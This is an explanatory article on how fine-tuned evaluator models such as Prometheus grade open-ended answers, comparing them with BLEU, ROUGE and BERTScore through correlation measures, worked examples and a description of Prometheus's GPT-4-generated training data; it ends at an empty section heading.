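# Prometheus and other fine-tuned evaluator models: how reliable their scores are and how they relate to BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore

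## What it means to grade an open-ended answer reliably

An evaluator model is a language model trained to grade text from other language models. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presented an early open example of the same name. The model takes a user's instruction, a response to that instruction, a rubric (a written criterion with a description of what earns each score) and a reference answer (an exemplary answer for comparison). It returns a written comment and a whole-number score from 1 to 5. Developers use such scores to compare models, to check whether a change to a model helped, and to select training data. These uses all assume that the score reflects the quality of the response.

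Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to a landlord about a boiler that broke a week ago. One good letter gives the date the heating failed and asks for a repair by Friday. Another begins with the small child in the flat and ends with a clause from the lease, and the two may not share a single sentence. A program that checks a response against a stored correct answer works for "What is 17 times 3?", but it would fail any good letter that differs from the stored one. Accepting near matches does not help much, because a copy of the stored letter that drops the "not" from "the boiler is not working" would pass despite reversing the tenant's complaint.

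### Graders and formats

People are the usual standard for grading open-ended answers, but they are slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore spent decades working on automatic substitutes (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*).

Classic metrics score a response by comparing it with a reference answer. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym can earn credit. In *Prometheus 2*, the paper on Prometheus's successor, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) describe all three as prone to false negatives, meaning they give low scores to good responses that differ from the reference.

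A language model can also do the grading. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that receives grading instructions but has no special training in grading. An evaluator model is trained specifically to grade. Either can take a rubric, so a user can ask for a grade on, say, firmness without rudeness.

Most language-model grading follows one of two formats. In direct assessment the grader scores a single response. The *Prometheus 2* paper writes this as a function:

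$$f_{direct}: (i, r, a, e) \mapsto (v, s), \quad s \in \{1,2,3,4,5\}$$

where $i$ is the instruction, $r$ the response, $a$ the reference answer, $e$ the rubric, $v$ the comment and $s$ the score. In pairwise ranking the grader receives two responses and picks the better one:

$$f_{pair}: (i, r_m, r_n, a, e) \mapsto (v, s), \quad s \in \{m, n\}$$

Here $e$ contains only the criterion, since there are no score levels to describe. Researchers usually test direct assessment by measuring how well the grader's scores correlate with human scores, and pairwise ranking by measuring how often the grader makes the same choice as humans.

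Kim and colleagues consider direct assessment harder than pairwise comparison, because the grader has no second response to compare with, but also more practical, because nobody has to supply one. Direct assessment also takes fewer judgments when there are many responses. Ten letters need ten gradings, but comparing each letter with every other would take 45 comparisons. A pairwise verdict also shows only which letter is better, not whether either is good.

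### Reliability and validity

A grader that gave every letter a 3 would be perfectly repeatable but useless, because it would score a persuasive letter the same as an insulting one.

Reliability is the degree to which a grader gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is the degree to which its score measures the quality of interest. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links reliability to random error, the scatter between repeated gradings, and validity to systematic error, such as a consistent bonus for long letters. Averaging many gradings reduces the scatter but does not remove the bonus.

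An evaluator model can give the same verdict every time and still be unreliable. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, but a user can fix the random seed so that the same input always produces the same verdict. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) argue in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* that this verdict is still a single draw from all the verdicts the model might have given. Fixing the seed doesn't make those possible verdicts vary any less, but the user no longer sees the variation.

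A valid grader must be more than stable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions: a verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and it should change when a small edit does. Some judges met the first condition but did poorly on the second, a milder form of the problem with a grader that always answers 3. Judges that scored at least 0.90 on the first condition scored 0.945 on it as a group, but only 0.319 on the second.

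Most researchers test a grader's validity by correlating its scores with human scores. Measurement theorists call this convergent validity, one of seven kinds of validity that Chehbouni and colleagues list. The test can be no better than the human scores it uses. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human grades. Three papers tested language-model judges on SummEval, but only one gave the judge the definition of fluency that the human graders had used, and the papers also used different scales.

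### Three correlation coefficients

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two lists of scores agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Three are common in this field, and Kim and colleagues used all of them to evaluate Prometheus.

Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

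Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks instead of scores. If there are no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of response $i$ among $n$ responses, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ works on pairs of responses. A pair is concordant if both graders put the same response ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs, and $T_x$ and $T_y$ pairs that tie on one list only, the version that allows for ties is

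$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_y)}}$$

The coefficients can disagree about which grader is better. Take five letters with invented scores from people, from a classic metric on a 0–100 scale, and from an evaluator model:

| Letter | People | Classic metric | Evaluator model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 98 | 5 |
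| Pearson with people | | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Spearman with people | | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Kendall with people | | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The metric puts all ten pairs in the human order, so its Kendall coefficient is 1. But its scores are close together until a large jump at letter E, so their relationship to the human scores is far from linear, and Pearson's $r$ is $180/\sqrt{10 \times 5800} = 0.75$. The evaluator model's scores are closer to linear, with $r = 12/\sqrt{10 \times 16} = 0.95$. However, it gives equal scores to both letters in two pairs that people separated, so $\tau_b = 8/\sqrt{8 \times 10} = 0.89$. The evaluator model therefore has a higher Pearson coefficient than the metric but a lower Kendall coefficient.

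This happens with real data too. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ranked 32 automatic graders by their agreement with people, using 12 ways of computing the correlation. On SummEval, no two of the 12 produced the same ranking.

Ties need particular care because a five-point scale produces so many of them. In the same study, the tie ratio was 0.45 for GPT-4 as a prompted judge on a 1–5 scale and 0.02 for one version of ROUGE. *Ties Matter* (2023) gives an example in which one metric misorders one pair out of 15 and another misorders six, if ties must also be predicted correctly. Under the existing versions of Kendall's coefficient, the first metric scores about the same as the second or worse, because correctly predicted ties earn no credit.

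### Krippendorff's alpha

A constant offset leaves all three coefficients untouched. If people give four letters 1, 2, 3 and 4 and an evaluator model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, every coefficient equals 1, although the two never once agree. Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011) sets out in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, does penalise the offset:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

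For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between scores for the same response. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, regardless of response, and represents the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when graders disagree more than expected by chance. In the offset example, $D_o = 1$ and $D_e = 3.43$, so alpha is 0.71.

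Alpha can also measure a grader's agreement with itself. Suppose an evaluator model grades four letters twice and returns the pairs 2–2, 3–3, 4–5 and 5–5. Alpha is 0.93. Now suppose the pairs are 4–4, 4–4, 4–4 and 4–5. The two runs still agree on three letters out of four and differ by one point on the other, but alpha is exactly 0. The scores in the second case barely separate the letters, so a one-point difference is as large as any in the data. At the extreme, the grader that always answers 3 has 100% raw agreement, but alpha and Pearson's $r$ are both undefined because its scores don't vary ($D_e$ is zero).

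Alpha also depends on how differences between ratings are counted. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, with four observers and twelve items, alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts the same, 0.815 if the values are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers on an evenly spaced scale. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8.

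### Item level and system level

A correlation also depends on what counts as one data point. Item-level correlation pools all the individual responses. System-level correlation first averages each model's scores and then correlates the averages, so that each model contributes a single point. If $x_{ij}$ is the grader's score and $z_{ij}$ the human score for model $i$ on item $j$, with $N$ models, $M$ items and any coefficient $c$, then

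$$r_{item} = c\big((x_{ij})_{\text{all } i,j},\ (z_{ij})_{\text{all } i,j}\big), \qquad r_{system} = c\big((\bar{x}_i)_{i=1}^{N},\ (\bar{z}_i)_{i=1}^{N}\big), \qquad \bar{x}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} x_{ij}$$

and likewise for $\bar{z}_i$.

Papers use different names for these correlations. Gao and colleagues call the pooled figure "global" and reserve "item level" for correlations within one model's outputs. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses a "sample-level" figure, computed by correlating the models' scores on each item and averaging the correlations over items.

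Four models that each answer three items are enough to pull the two levels apart. The scores are again invented:

| Model | People (mean) | Grader X (mean) | Grader Y (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 (2.00) | 2, 1, 3 (2.00) | 1, 3, 5 (3.00) |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 (2.33) | 2, 1, 4 (2.33) | 1, 3, 4 (2.67) |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4 (2.67) | 4, 1, 3 (2.67) | 1, 2, 4 (2.33) |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5 (3.00) | 5, 1, 3 (3.00) | 1, 2, 3 (2.00) |
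| Item-level Pearson | | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| System-level Pearson | | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Grader X ranks the four models perfectly, but its scores have no linear correlation with the quality of individual responses. Grader Y has a respectable correlation of 0.71 over the twelve responses, even though it ranks the models in exactly the reverse order. The correlation is high because every model does badly on the first item and well on the third, and Y's scores follow that pattern.

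Real graders mostly resemble a mild version of X. GPT-4, prompted to score on a 1–5 scale, had an average correlation across the datasets of Gao and colleagues of 0.92 at system level, 0.51 over pooled responses and 0.31 within a single model's outputs. The corresponding figures for the classic metric ROUGE-L were 0.53, 0.20 and −0.03. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites correlations for BLEU on translation into English that are above 0.9 at system level and below 0.5 for single segments. Averaging cancels random error, so a grader that is noisy on each letter can still rank models correctly.

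High system-level correlations need some caution because they rest on few data points. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (Shimorina, 2018) compared nine text-generation systems and found that every correlation between metrics and human judgments was statistically significant across sentences, but only one was significant across systems. The spread of the systems also matters, because it is easy to tell a strong model from a very weak one, but most developers are choosing between two similar ones. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) tested pairs of summarisation systems whose automatic scores differed only by the small amounts researchers commonly report. On these pairs, its best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgments fell to near 0.

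Headline correlations for different graders may not be comparable. According to Oliva and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE were first validated at the system level, whereas Prometheus was validated on single responses.

### Why researchers built open evaluators

By 2023 many researchers were already prompting GPT-4 to grade answers. Kim and colleagues wanted an alternative, partly because of the cost. They estimated that using GPT-4 to evaluate four model variants in four sizes on 1,000 items could cost over 2,000 US dollars. They also objected that outsiders cannot inspect a closed model or improve it as a grader, and that relying on one gives a private company control over the standard for evaluation.

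Their remaining reason, uncontrolled versioning, bears most directly on reliability. A company can update a closed model without warning, so the same response may later get a different score. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) documented substantial shifts in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within a short period. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A company can also withdraw a model altogether. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026 as the end of API access to two GPT-4 versions that had served as comparison graders for Prometheus 2.

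Replacing the judge model affects accuracy more in some cases than in others. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) held the responses fixed and swapped the prompted judge. Replacing a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters with one with 4 billion raised accuracy on a set of difficult comparisons from 0.463 to 0.617, while moving between successive releases of the MiniMax M2 series changed pairwise accuracy by at most 0.022. Users of a closed model cannot know in advance whether the next change will be large or small, but anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using the same version.

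Kim and colleagues first tried prompting existing open models to act as judges, without special training. They found that even the largest, with 70 billion parameters, graded less well than the closed models when using a custom rubric.

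## How BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore score a response

The classic metrics have none of the drawbacks that Kim and colleagues found in GPT-4. They cost almost nothing, anyone can inspect them, and they give the same score every time if the user keeps the same software. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) timed one version of BLEU at 0.0008 seconds per response. A relatively small reward model (a model trained to predict with a single number how much people will like a response), with 8 billion parameters, took 0.039 seconds. However, the classic metrics measure how closely a response resembles a reference answer, which is not the same as how good it is.

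For example, someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the reference answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The response "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is wrong, while "Canberra is Australia's seat of government" is right. All three sentences have six tokens (the words or word pieces that a metric compares), counting "Australia's" as one.

### BLEU

BLEU dates from 2002 and was designed for machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens, and asks what share of the response's n-grams also occur in the reference. This share is the precision $p_n$:

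$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{response}}(g),\ \max_k \text{count}_{\text{ref}_k}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{response}}(g)}$$

The sums run over the distinct n-grams $g$ in the response, and $k$ runs over the references if there are several. The minimum stops repetition from inflating the precision. For example, if the reference contains "the" once, the response "the the the the the the" has a unigram precision of 1/6 instead of 1.

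BLEU then takes a geometric mean of the precisions, usually for $n$ from 1 to 4 with equal weights $w_n$, and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the response and $r$ is the length of the reference or, if there are several, of the one closest in length to the response. Precision alone would favour short responses. The fragment "The capital of Australia" has a precision of 1 at every $n$, and only the penalty, $e^{1-6/4} = 0.61$, lowers its score. The penalty also lowers the scores of good short answers, such as the one-word answer "Canberra", for which it is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007.

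The Sydney answer matches five of six single tokens, four of five pairs, three of four triples and two of three runs of four. The product of these fractions is 1/3, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of 0.76. The correct answer shares three single tokens with the reference ("Canberra", "is" and "of") but no pairs, so $p_2$ is zero, which makes the whole score zero.

Zeros like this are common when BLEU is calculated for one sentence at a time. The original metric adds up matches over a whole test set before dividing, so a sentence without a matching four-word sequence has little effect on the score. Users who score single responses usually apply smoothing, which keeps the precisions above zero. One method, adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of every precision, gives the correct answer a score of 0.26 and the Sydney answer a score of 0.81.

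### ROUGE

ROUGE followed in 2004 as a tool for grading summaries. Lin, in *ROUGE*, defines a family of measures, of which ROUGE-N is the closest to BLEU. The main difference is the denominator. ROUGE-N divides by the number of n-grams in the reference, so it measures recall, the share of the reference that the response covers:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{g \in \text{ref}} \text{count}_{\text{match}}(g)}{\sum_{g \in \text{ref}} \text{count}(g)}$$

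ROUGE-L drops the fixed $n$. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest series of tokens that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For a reference $X$ of $m$ tokens and a response $Y$ of $n$ tokens,

$$R = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the F1 score, which weights recall and precision equally. In the summarisation contests for which Lin built the tool, $\beta$ was so large that only recall counted.

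In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one pair of adjacent words with it, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest shared subsequence, gives the first 0.75 and the second, which reverses who killed whom, 0.5. But it counts only one subsequence, so "the gunman police killed" also gets 0.5, even though it contains two of the reference's word pairs.

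Sensitivity to word order lowers the score of the correct answer about Canberra. The longest common subsequence of the reference and the Sydney answer has five tokens, for an F1 of 5/6, or 0.83. The correct answer has "Canberra", "is" and "of" in the reverse of their order in the reference, so the longest common subsequence is a single token and F1 is 1/6, or 0.17. If the software splits "Australia's" into "Australia" and "s", the answers share another word, but it is also out of order, and the score falls to 0.15.

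A second reference should help, such as "Australia's seat of government is Canberra", which has the same six words as the correct answer in a different order. BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it appears in either reference, while ROUGE scores the response against each reference and keeps the highest score.

| Metric | Sydney (wrong), one reference | Seat of government (right), one reference | Sydney (wrong), two references | Seat of government (right), two references |
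|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The correct answer gains a lot, but only ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, now puts it first.

### BERTScore

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model such as BERT converts each token into a vector, called a contextual embedding because the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. Two vectors that point in nearly the same direction have a cosine similarity near 1. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, match each token to its most similar token in the other text and average the results. Let the reference have $m$ tokens with vectors $u_1, \dots, u_m$ and the response $n$ tokens with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, all scaled to length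 1, so that the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine similarity. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\,(u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\,(u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

BERTScore greedily matches each token to the most similar token in the other text, even if another token has already been matched to it. Optional inverse document frequency weighting makes rare words count more than common ones.

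Raw BERTScore values fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, $(F-b)/(1-b)$, where $F$ is the raw score and $b$ is the average score of randomly paired sentences. Rescaling doesn't change any rankings. For one German-to-English translation system, it turned 0.943 into 0.664, which implies a $b$ of about 0.83. With that $b$, a raw score of 0.85 would be barely higher than the average for unrelated sentences.

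This design fixes part of the problem in the Canberra example. "Australia's" can match "Australia", "seat of government" can match "capital", and the matching step itself doesn't penalize differences in word order. Zhang and colleagues give a similar case. With the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", whereas BERTScore can pair "imported" with "foreign". BERTScore also agreed more closely than BLEU with human judgments of single translated sentences. Its Kendall correlation with those judgments was 0.55 for German to English, against 0.42 for BLEU, and 0.26 for Chinese to English, against 0.18.

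BERTScore does much less to penalize the wrong answer, "Sydney". With invented similarities of 0.98 for each of the five shared words and 0.85 for "Canberra" and "Sydney", two Australian cities in the same position, recall is $(5 \times 0.98 + 0.85)/6 = 0.96$. The correct answer would need an average match above 0.96 across six tokens to score higher, and most of those tokens have no exact counterpart. Weighting rare words more heavily helps only to the extent that the embeddings distinguish the two cities.

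Zhang and colleagues found this kind of failure in their own data. They ranked 560 pairs of translations and references from most to least similar, once by human judgment and once by BERTScore. One translation said poor English was an obstacle to finding work, where the reference said poor German. People ranked this pair 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another translation gave a man's height as 1.80 metres, where the reference had 5ft 11in. People ranked that pair 124th, but BERTScore ranked it 551st.

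Numbers are a recurring problem for BERTScore. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) includes a case where changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%. In a financial example from *FinNuE* (2025), two sentences whose figures differed by 36 percentage points scored 0.976, while two that differed by only 0.44 points scored 0.964. BERTScore also has trouble with opposites, because words such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and so get similar embeddings. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) attributes the metric's average score of 0.85 on translations with one error that badly distorted the sentiment to this similarity, although outright nonsense scored far lower.

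Zhang and colleagues also tested sentence pairs in which swapped words change the meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often each metric scored a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. BLEU reached 0.53 and ROUGE-L 0.54. BERTScore did clearly better at 0.69, but still got nearly a third of these comparisons wrong.

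BERTScore is not always a better choice than ROUGE. Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, correlated metric scores with human ratings of relevance at system level. On long scientific papers, ROUGE-1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 and BERTScore 0.32. On government reports, ROUGE-1 had 0.92 and BERTScore 0.91. Each set covered only 12 systems and 18 documents, so the gap on scientific papers may be partly due to chance.

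### Good answers that differ from the reference

The standard objection to all these metrics is that they produce the false negatives Kim and colleagues pointed out, such as the low scores for the correct answer about Canberra. The problem is probably worst in open-ended chat, where a request may have thousands of good answers.

Chang and colleagues tested BLEU on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' responses and vote for the better one. They left out ties. The dataset has no reference answers, so they had other language models write them. For each prompt, they picked the response with the higher BLEU score and checked whether the user had voted for it.

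| Way of choosing the better response | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The last row has two figures because Chang and colleagues give 75.6% in their introduction and 77.6% in their results, without explaining the difference. BLEU is 1.4 points below the first figure and 3.4 below the second. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so the results don't establish a clear order between BLEU and the reward models. BLEU's nine-point lead over choosing the longer response is much less likely to be due to chance.

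BLEU can do well on these tests despite scoring the Sydney answer higher, partly because the tests need only a comparison. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The better response had headings for both languages and the correct figure of 6.1 billion, and it scored 0.18 against 0.10 for the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.18 is very low for a good answer, so the objection is right about the level of the scores. But both responses scored low, and the better one still scored higher. BLEU also has more text to match in longer responses. In a six-word sentence, one wrong word can outweigh everything else, whereas a response of several paragraphs contains many names, figures and formatting marks that a good reference is likely to share.

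This supports using BLEU to choose between two responses to the same prompt when the references are good, but not to grade a single response, as direct assessment requires. In the same study, ROUGE-L and BERTScore reached agreement similar to BLEU's with one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score did better than either alone, which suggests that their errors only partly overlap.

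A harder test is to train a model to maximise the metric, because training tends to exploit whatever the metric rewards by mistake. Chang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward and to 45.9 with the 8-billion-parameter reward model. A prompted judge graded those benchmarks, so the researchers also had two people compare 120 pairs of responses. The first person rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the other model in 67.5% of pairs. The second did so in 52.5% and preferred the other model in the remaining 47.5%. Both people had helped write the paper, but they didn't know which model had written which response.

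In a larger sample of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and code and did poorly in mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues suggest that equivalent expressions are the cause. If the reference ends "the probability is 0.25", then "the probability is 1/4" and "the probability is 0.75" each miss only the last token, and BLEU gives them the same score. If the software splits 1/4 at the slash, the correct answer scores lower than the wrong one. The good result for writing is more surprising, because the standard objection would predict the most trouble there.

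### The quality of the reference

The choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of metric. With one reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time, so adding four more references can have raised agreement by only about two percentage points. With a reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, BLEU agreed with users less often than a rule of always choosing the longer response.

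A strong model does not necessarily write good references. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest reference writers, but its references were about 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude. Across the reference models, a larger mismatch in length went with lower agreement with users (a correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues think the many unmatched n-grams obscure the useful ones.

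The brevity penalty probably contributes as well. For responses of 100 and 120 tokens, the penalties are 0.55 and 0.72 against a 160-token reference, so the longer response gets a multiplier 1.3 times as large. Against a 450-token reference, the penalties are 0.03 and 0.06, and the longer response's multiplier is more than twice as large. An overlong reference thus pushes BLEU towards scoring the longer response higher regardless of its content. Using several references reduces the effect, because the penalty is based on the one closest in length to the response.

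The same problem also appeared in training. In a smaller run, Qwen2.5-7B reached an average of 42.4 with Claude's references but only 34.6 with Gemini's, almost the same as before training.

References written by people also have faults. Maynez and colleagues (2020), cited by Gigant and colleagues, studied the human-written summaries in XSum, a collection of news articles, and found that 76.9% contained at least one word the article didn't support. A metric that compares responses with such a summary gives them higher scores for repeating the unsupported words than for leaving them out. Gigant and colleagues tested the effect of bad references by replacing a growing share of the references with three random sentences from the source document. As that share grew, the system-level correlation between ROUGE-1 and human ratings fell.

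Better references can make a metric more valid while lowering its scores. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) paraphrased the reference translations in a machine translation test. The original references and the systems' output had both kept much of the source language's sentence structure, so BLEU found many matches that had little to do with meaning. With the paraphrased references, BLEU scores dropped sharply but correlated better with human judgments.

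## How Prometheus is trained and how it produces a score

Prometheus also receives a reference answer as one part of a long prompt, but no formula measures how much the response overlaps with it. The model writes a short review and ends it with a numerical score, which it generates in the same way as any other text.

### One grading call

A user who wants a grade for the letter about the broken boiler fills in a template with the tenant's request, the letter, a reference letter labelled as deserving a 5, and a rubric such as this one:

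> Is the letter firm without being rude?
>
> Score 1: The letter insults the landlord or never asks for a repair.
>
> Score 2: The letter asks for a repair, but the tone is hostile or so apologetic that the landlord could ignore it.
>
> Score 3: The letter is polite and asks for a repair, but sets no deadline.
>
> Score 4: The letter is polite and sets a deadline, but a phrase or two sounds sharp or hesitant.
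>
> Score 5: The letter is polite throughout and states the problem, the request and the deadline plainly.

The template contains a fixed instruction to write detailed feedback based strictly on this rubric, followed by the marker `[RESULT]` and a whole number from 1 to 5. For a courteous letter without a deadline, the output might be: "The letter is courteous and describes the fault clearly, but it leaves the landlord free to choose when to act. `[RESULT]` 3". A short script then saves the number after the marker.

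Kim and colleagues found that general models often failed to keep to this format. They built Prometheus from Llama-2-Chat, an open chat model from Meta. Before the extra training, Llama-2-Chat often wrote things like "Score: 4 out of 5", so they needed additional rules to extract its scores.

The feedback comes before the score for a reason. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If $x$ is the completed template, $v$ the feedback and $s$ the score, then

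$$p(v, s \mid x) = p(v \mid x)\; p(s \mid x, v)$$

The score therefore depends on the feedback the model writes. A 3 becomes more likely if the feedback focuses on the missing deadline, and a 4 if it focuses on the courteous tone. Kim and colleagues ran Prometheus at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the choice of words partly random. They found the feedback less meaningful at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. *BoRP* (2026), however, used a later Prometheus model as a baseline and ran it at 0. Whether a reported Prometheus score could change if the model were run again therefore depends on the temperature used in the paper.

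Prometheus scores one criterion per call. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well judges evaluate plans for using software tools, called Prometheus 2 four times per plan to get four scores, changing only the rubric.

Prometheus 2 can also compare two responses, in which case its output ends in A or B. Some users combine comparison with scoring. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), a Prometheus judge compares each pair of responses twice to check whether their order affects the verdict. If the two verdicts disagree, the judge scores each response separately.

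### The Feedback Collection

The training data for the first Prometheus, called the Feedback Collection, came almost entirely from GPT-4. Kim and colleagues wrote only 50 seed rubrics. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time and asked it to invent a new one and then paraphrase it, so that Prometheus would learn to handle similar rubrics in different words. Ten rounds brought the total to 1,000 rubrics. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, 20,000 in all, each with a reference answer. For each instruction it also wrote five responses, one for each score, which made 100,000 responses in total, each with feedback.

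Kim and colleagues chose the score for each training response before GPT-4 wrote it. The prompt asked GPT-4 for a response that would get, say, a 2 under the rubric, and for feedback explaining that score. This let them balance the data, with 20,000 responses for each score, so that Prometheus could not do well in training by always guessing the same number. The prompt also asked for the same number of sentences as the reference answer, and responses at every score average about 200 tokens. Graders built on language models tend to favour long responses, but Prometheus is unlikely to learn that preference from this data.

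Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned two sizes of Llama-2-Chat, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to reproduce the feedback and the score. If $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the feedback, the marker and the score, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Two things follow from this formula. Nearly all of the $T$ tokens belong to the feedback, so most of the training concerns its wording. The loss also treats the five scores as unrelated symbols. When the right score is 5, a model that puts its remaining probability on 4 incurs the same loss as one that puts it on 1. Any sense that 4 is closer to 5 has to come from the text of the rubrics and the feedback, or from what the model learned earlier.

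### What Prometheus can inherit from GPT-4

Each score in the Feedback Collection is the one GPT-4 was told to write a response for, and GPT-4 did not always produce a response that deserved it. When Kim and colleagues had the same version of GPT-4 grade new responses made by the same procedure, its scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.74 with the intended ones. The 13-billion-parameter Prometheus reached 0.86, but this does not make it a better grader than GPT-4 because, as Kim and colleagues point out, they had trained it on data of exactly this kind. It had learned to recognise what GPT-4 writes when asked for a 2, which is not quite the same as recognising a response that deserves a 2.

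GPT-4's style also shaped the top of the scale. The prompt for reference answers specified text that looks like a normal answer from a well-prompted GPT-4, with several paragraphs, a list or step-by-step reasoning unless the rubric called for brevity. Few of the responses scored 5 are therefore written in a very different style. The low-scoring responses may be even less realistic, because GPT-4 wrote them to imitate bad work, and a weak model that misunderstands a question may make different mistakes.

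Training a model on GPT-4's feedback passes on GPT-4's style more easily than its ability. Kim and colleagues give the example of a puzzle about a man who faces a pole just after sunrise and sees its shadow fall to his right. The shadow points west, so he is facing south. A chatbot had answered east. GPT-4's feedback gave the correct answer, south, and it scored the response 3. Prometheus scored it 1, but its feedback confidently gave the wrong answer, west. The human annotators still criticized GPT-4's feedback as too abstract.

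In another example, a program meant to count one word in a file compares each word with itself, so it counts every word. GPT-4 spotted the error and gave the program a 3, but Prometheus praised it as correct and well documented and gave it a 5. Fluent feedback is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

### Removing the rubric or the written feedback

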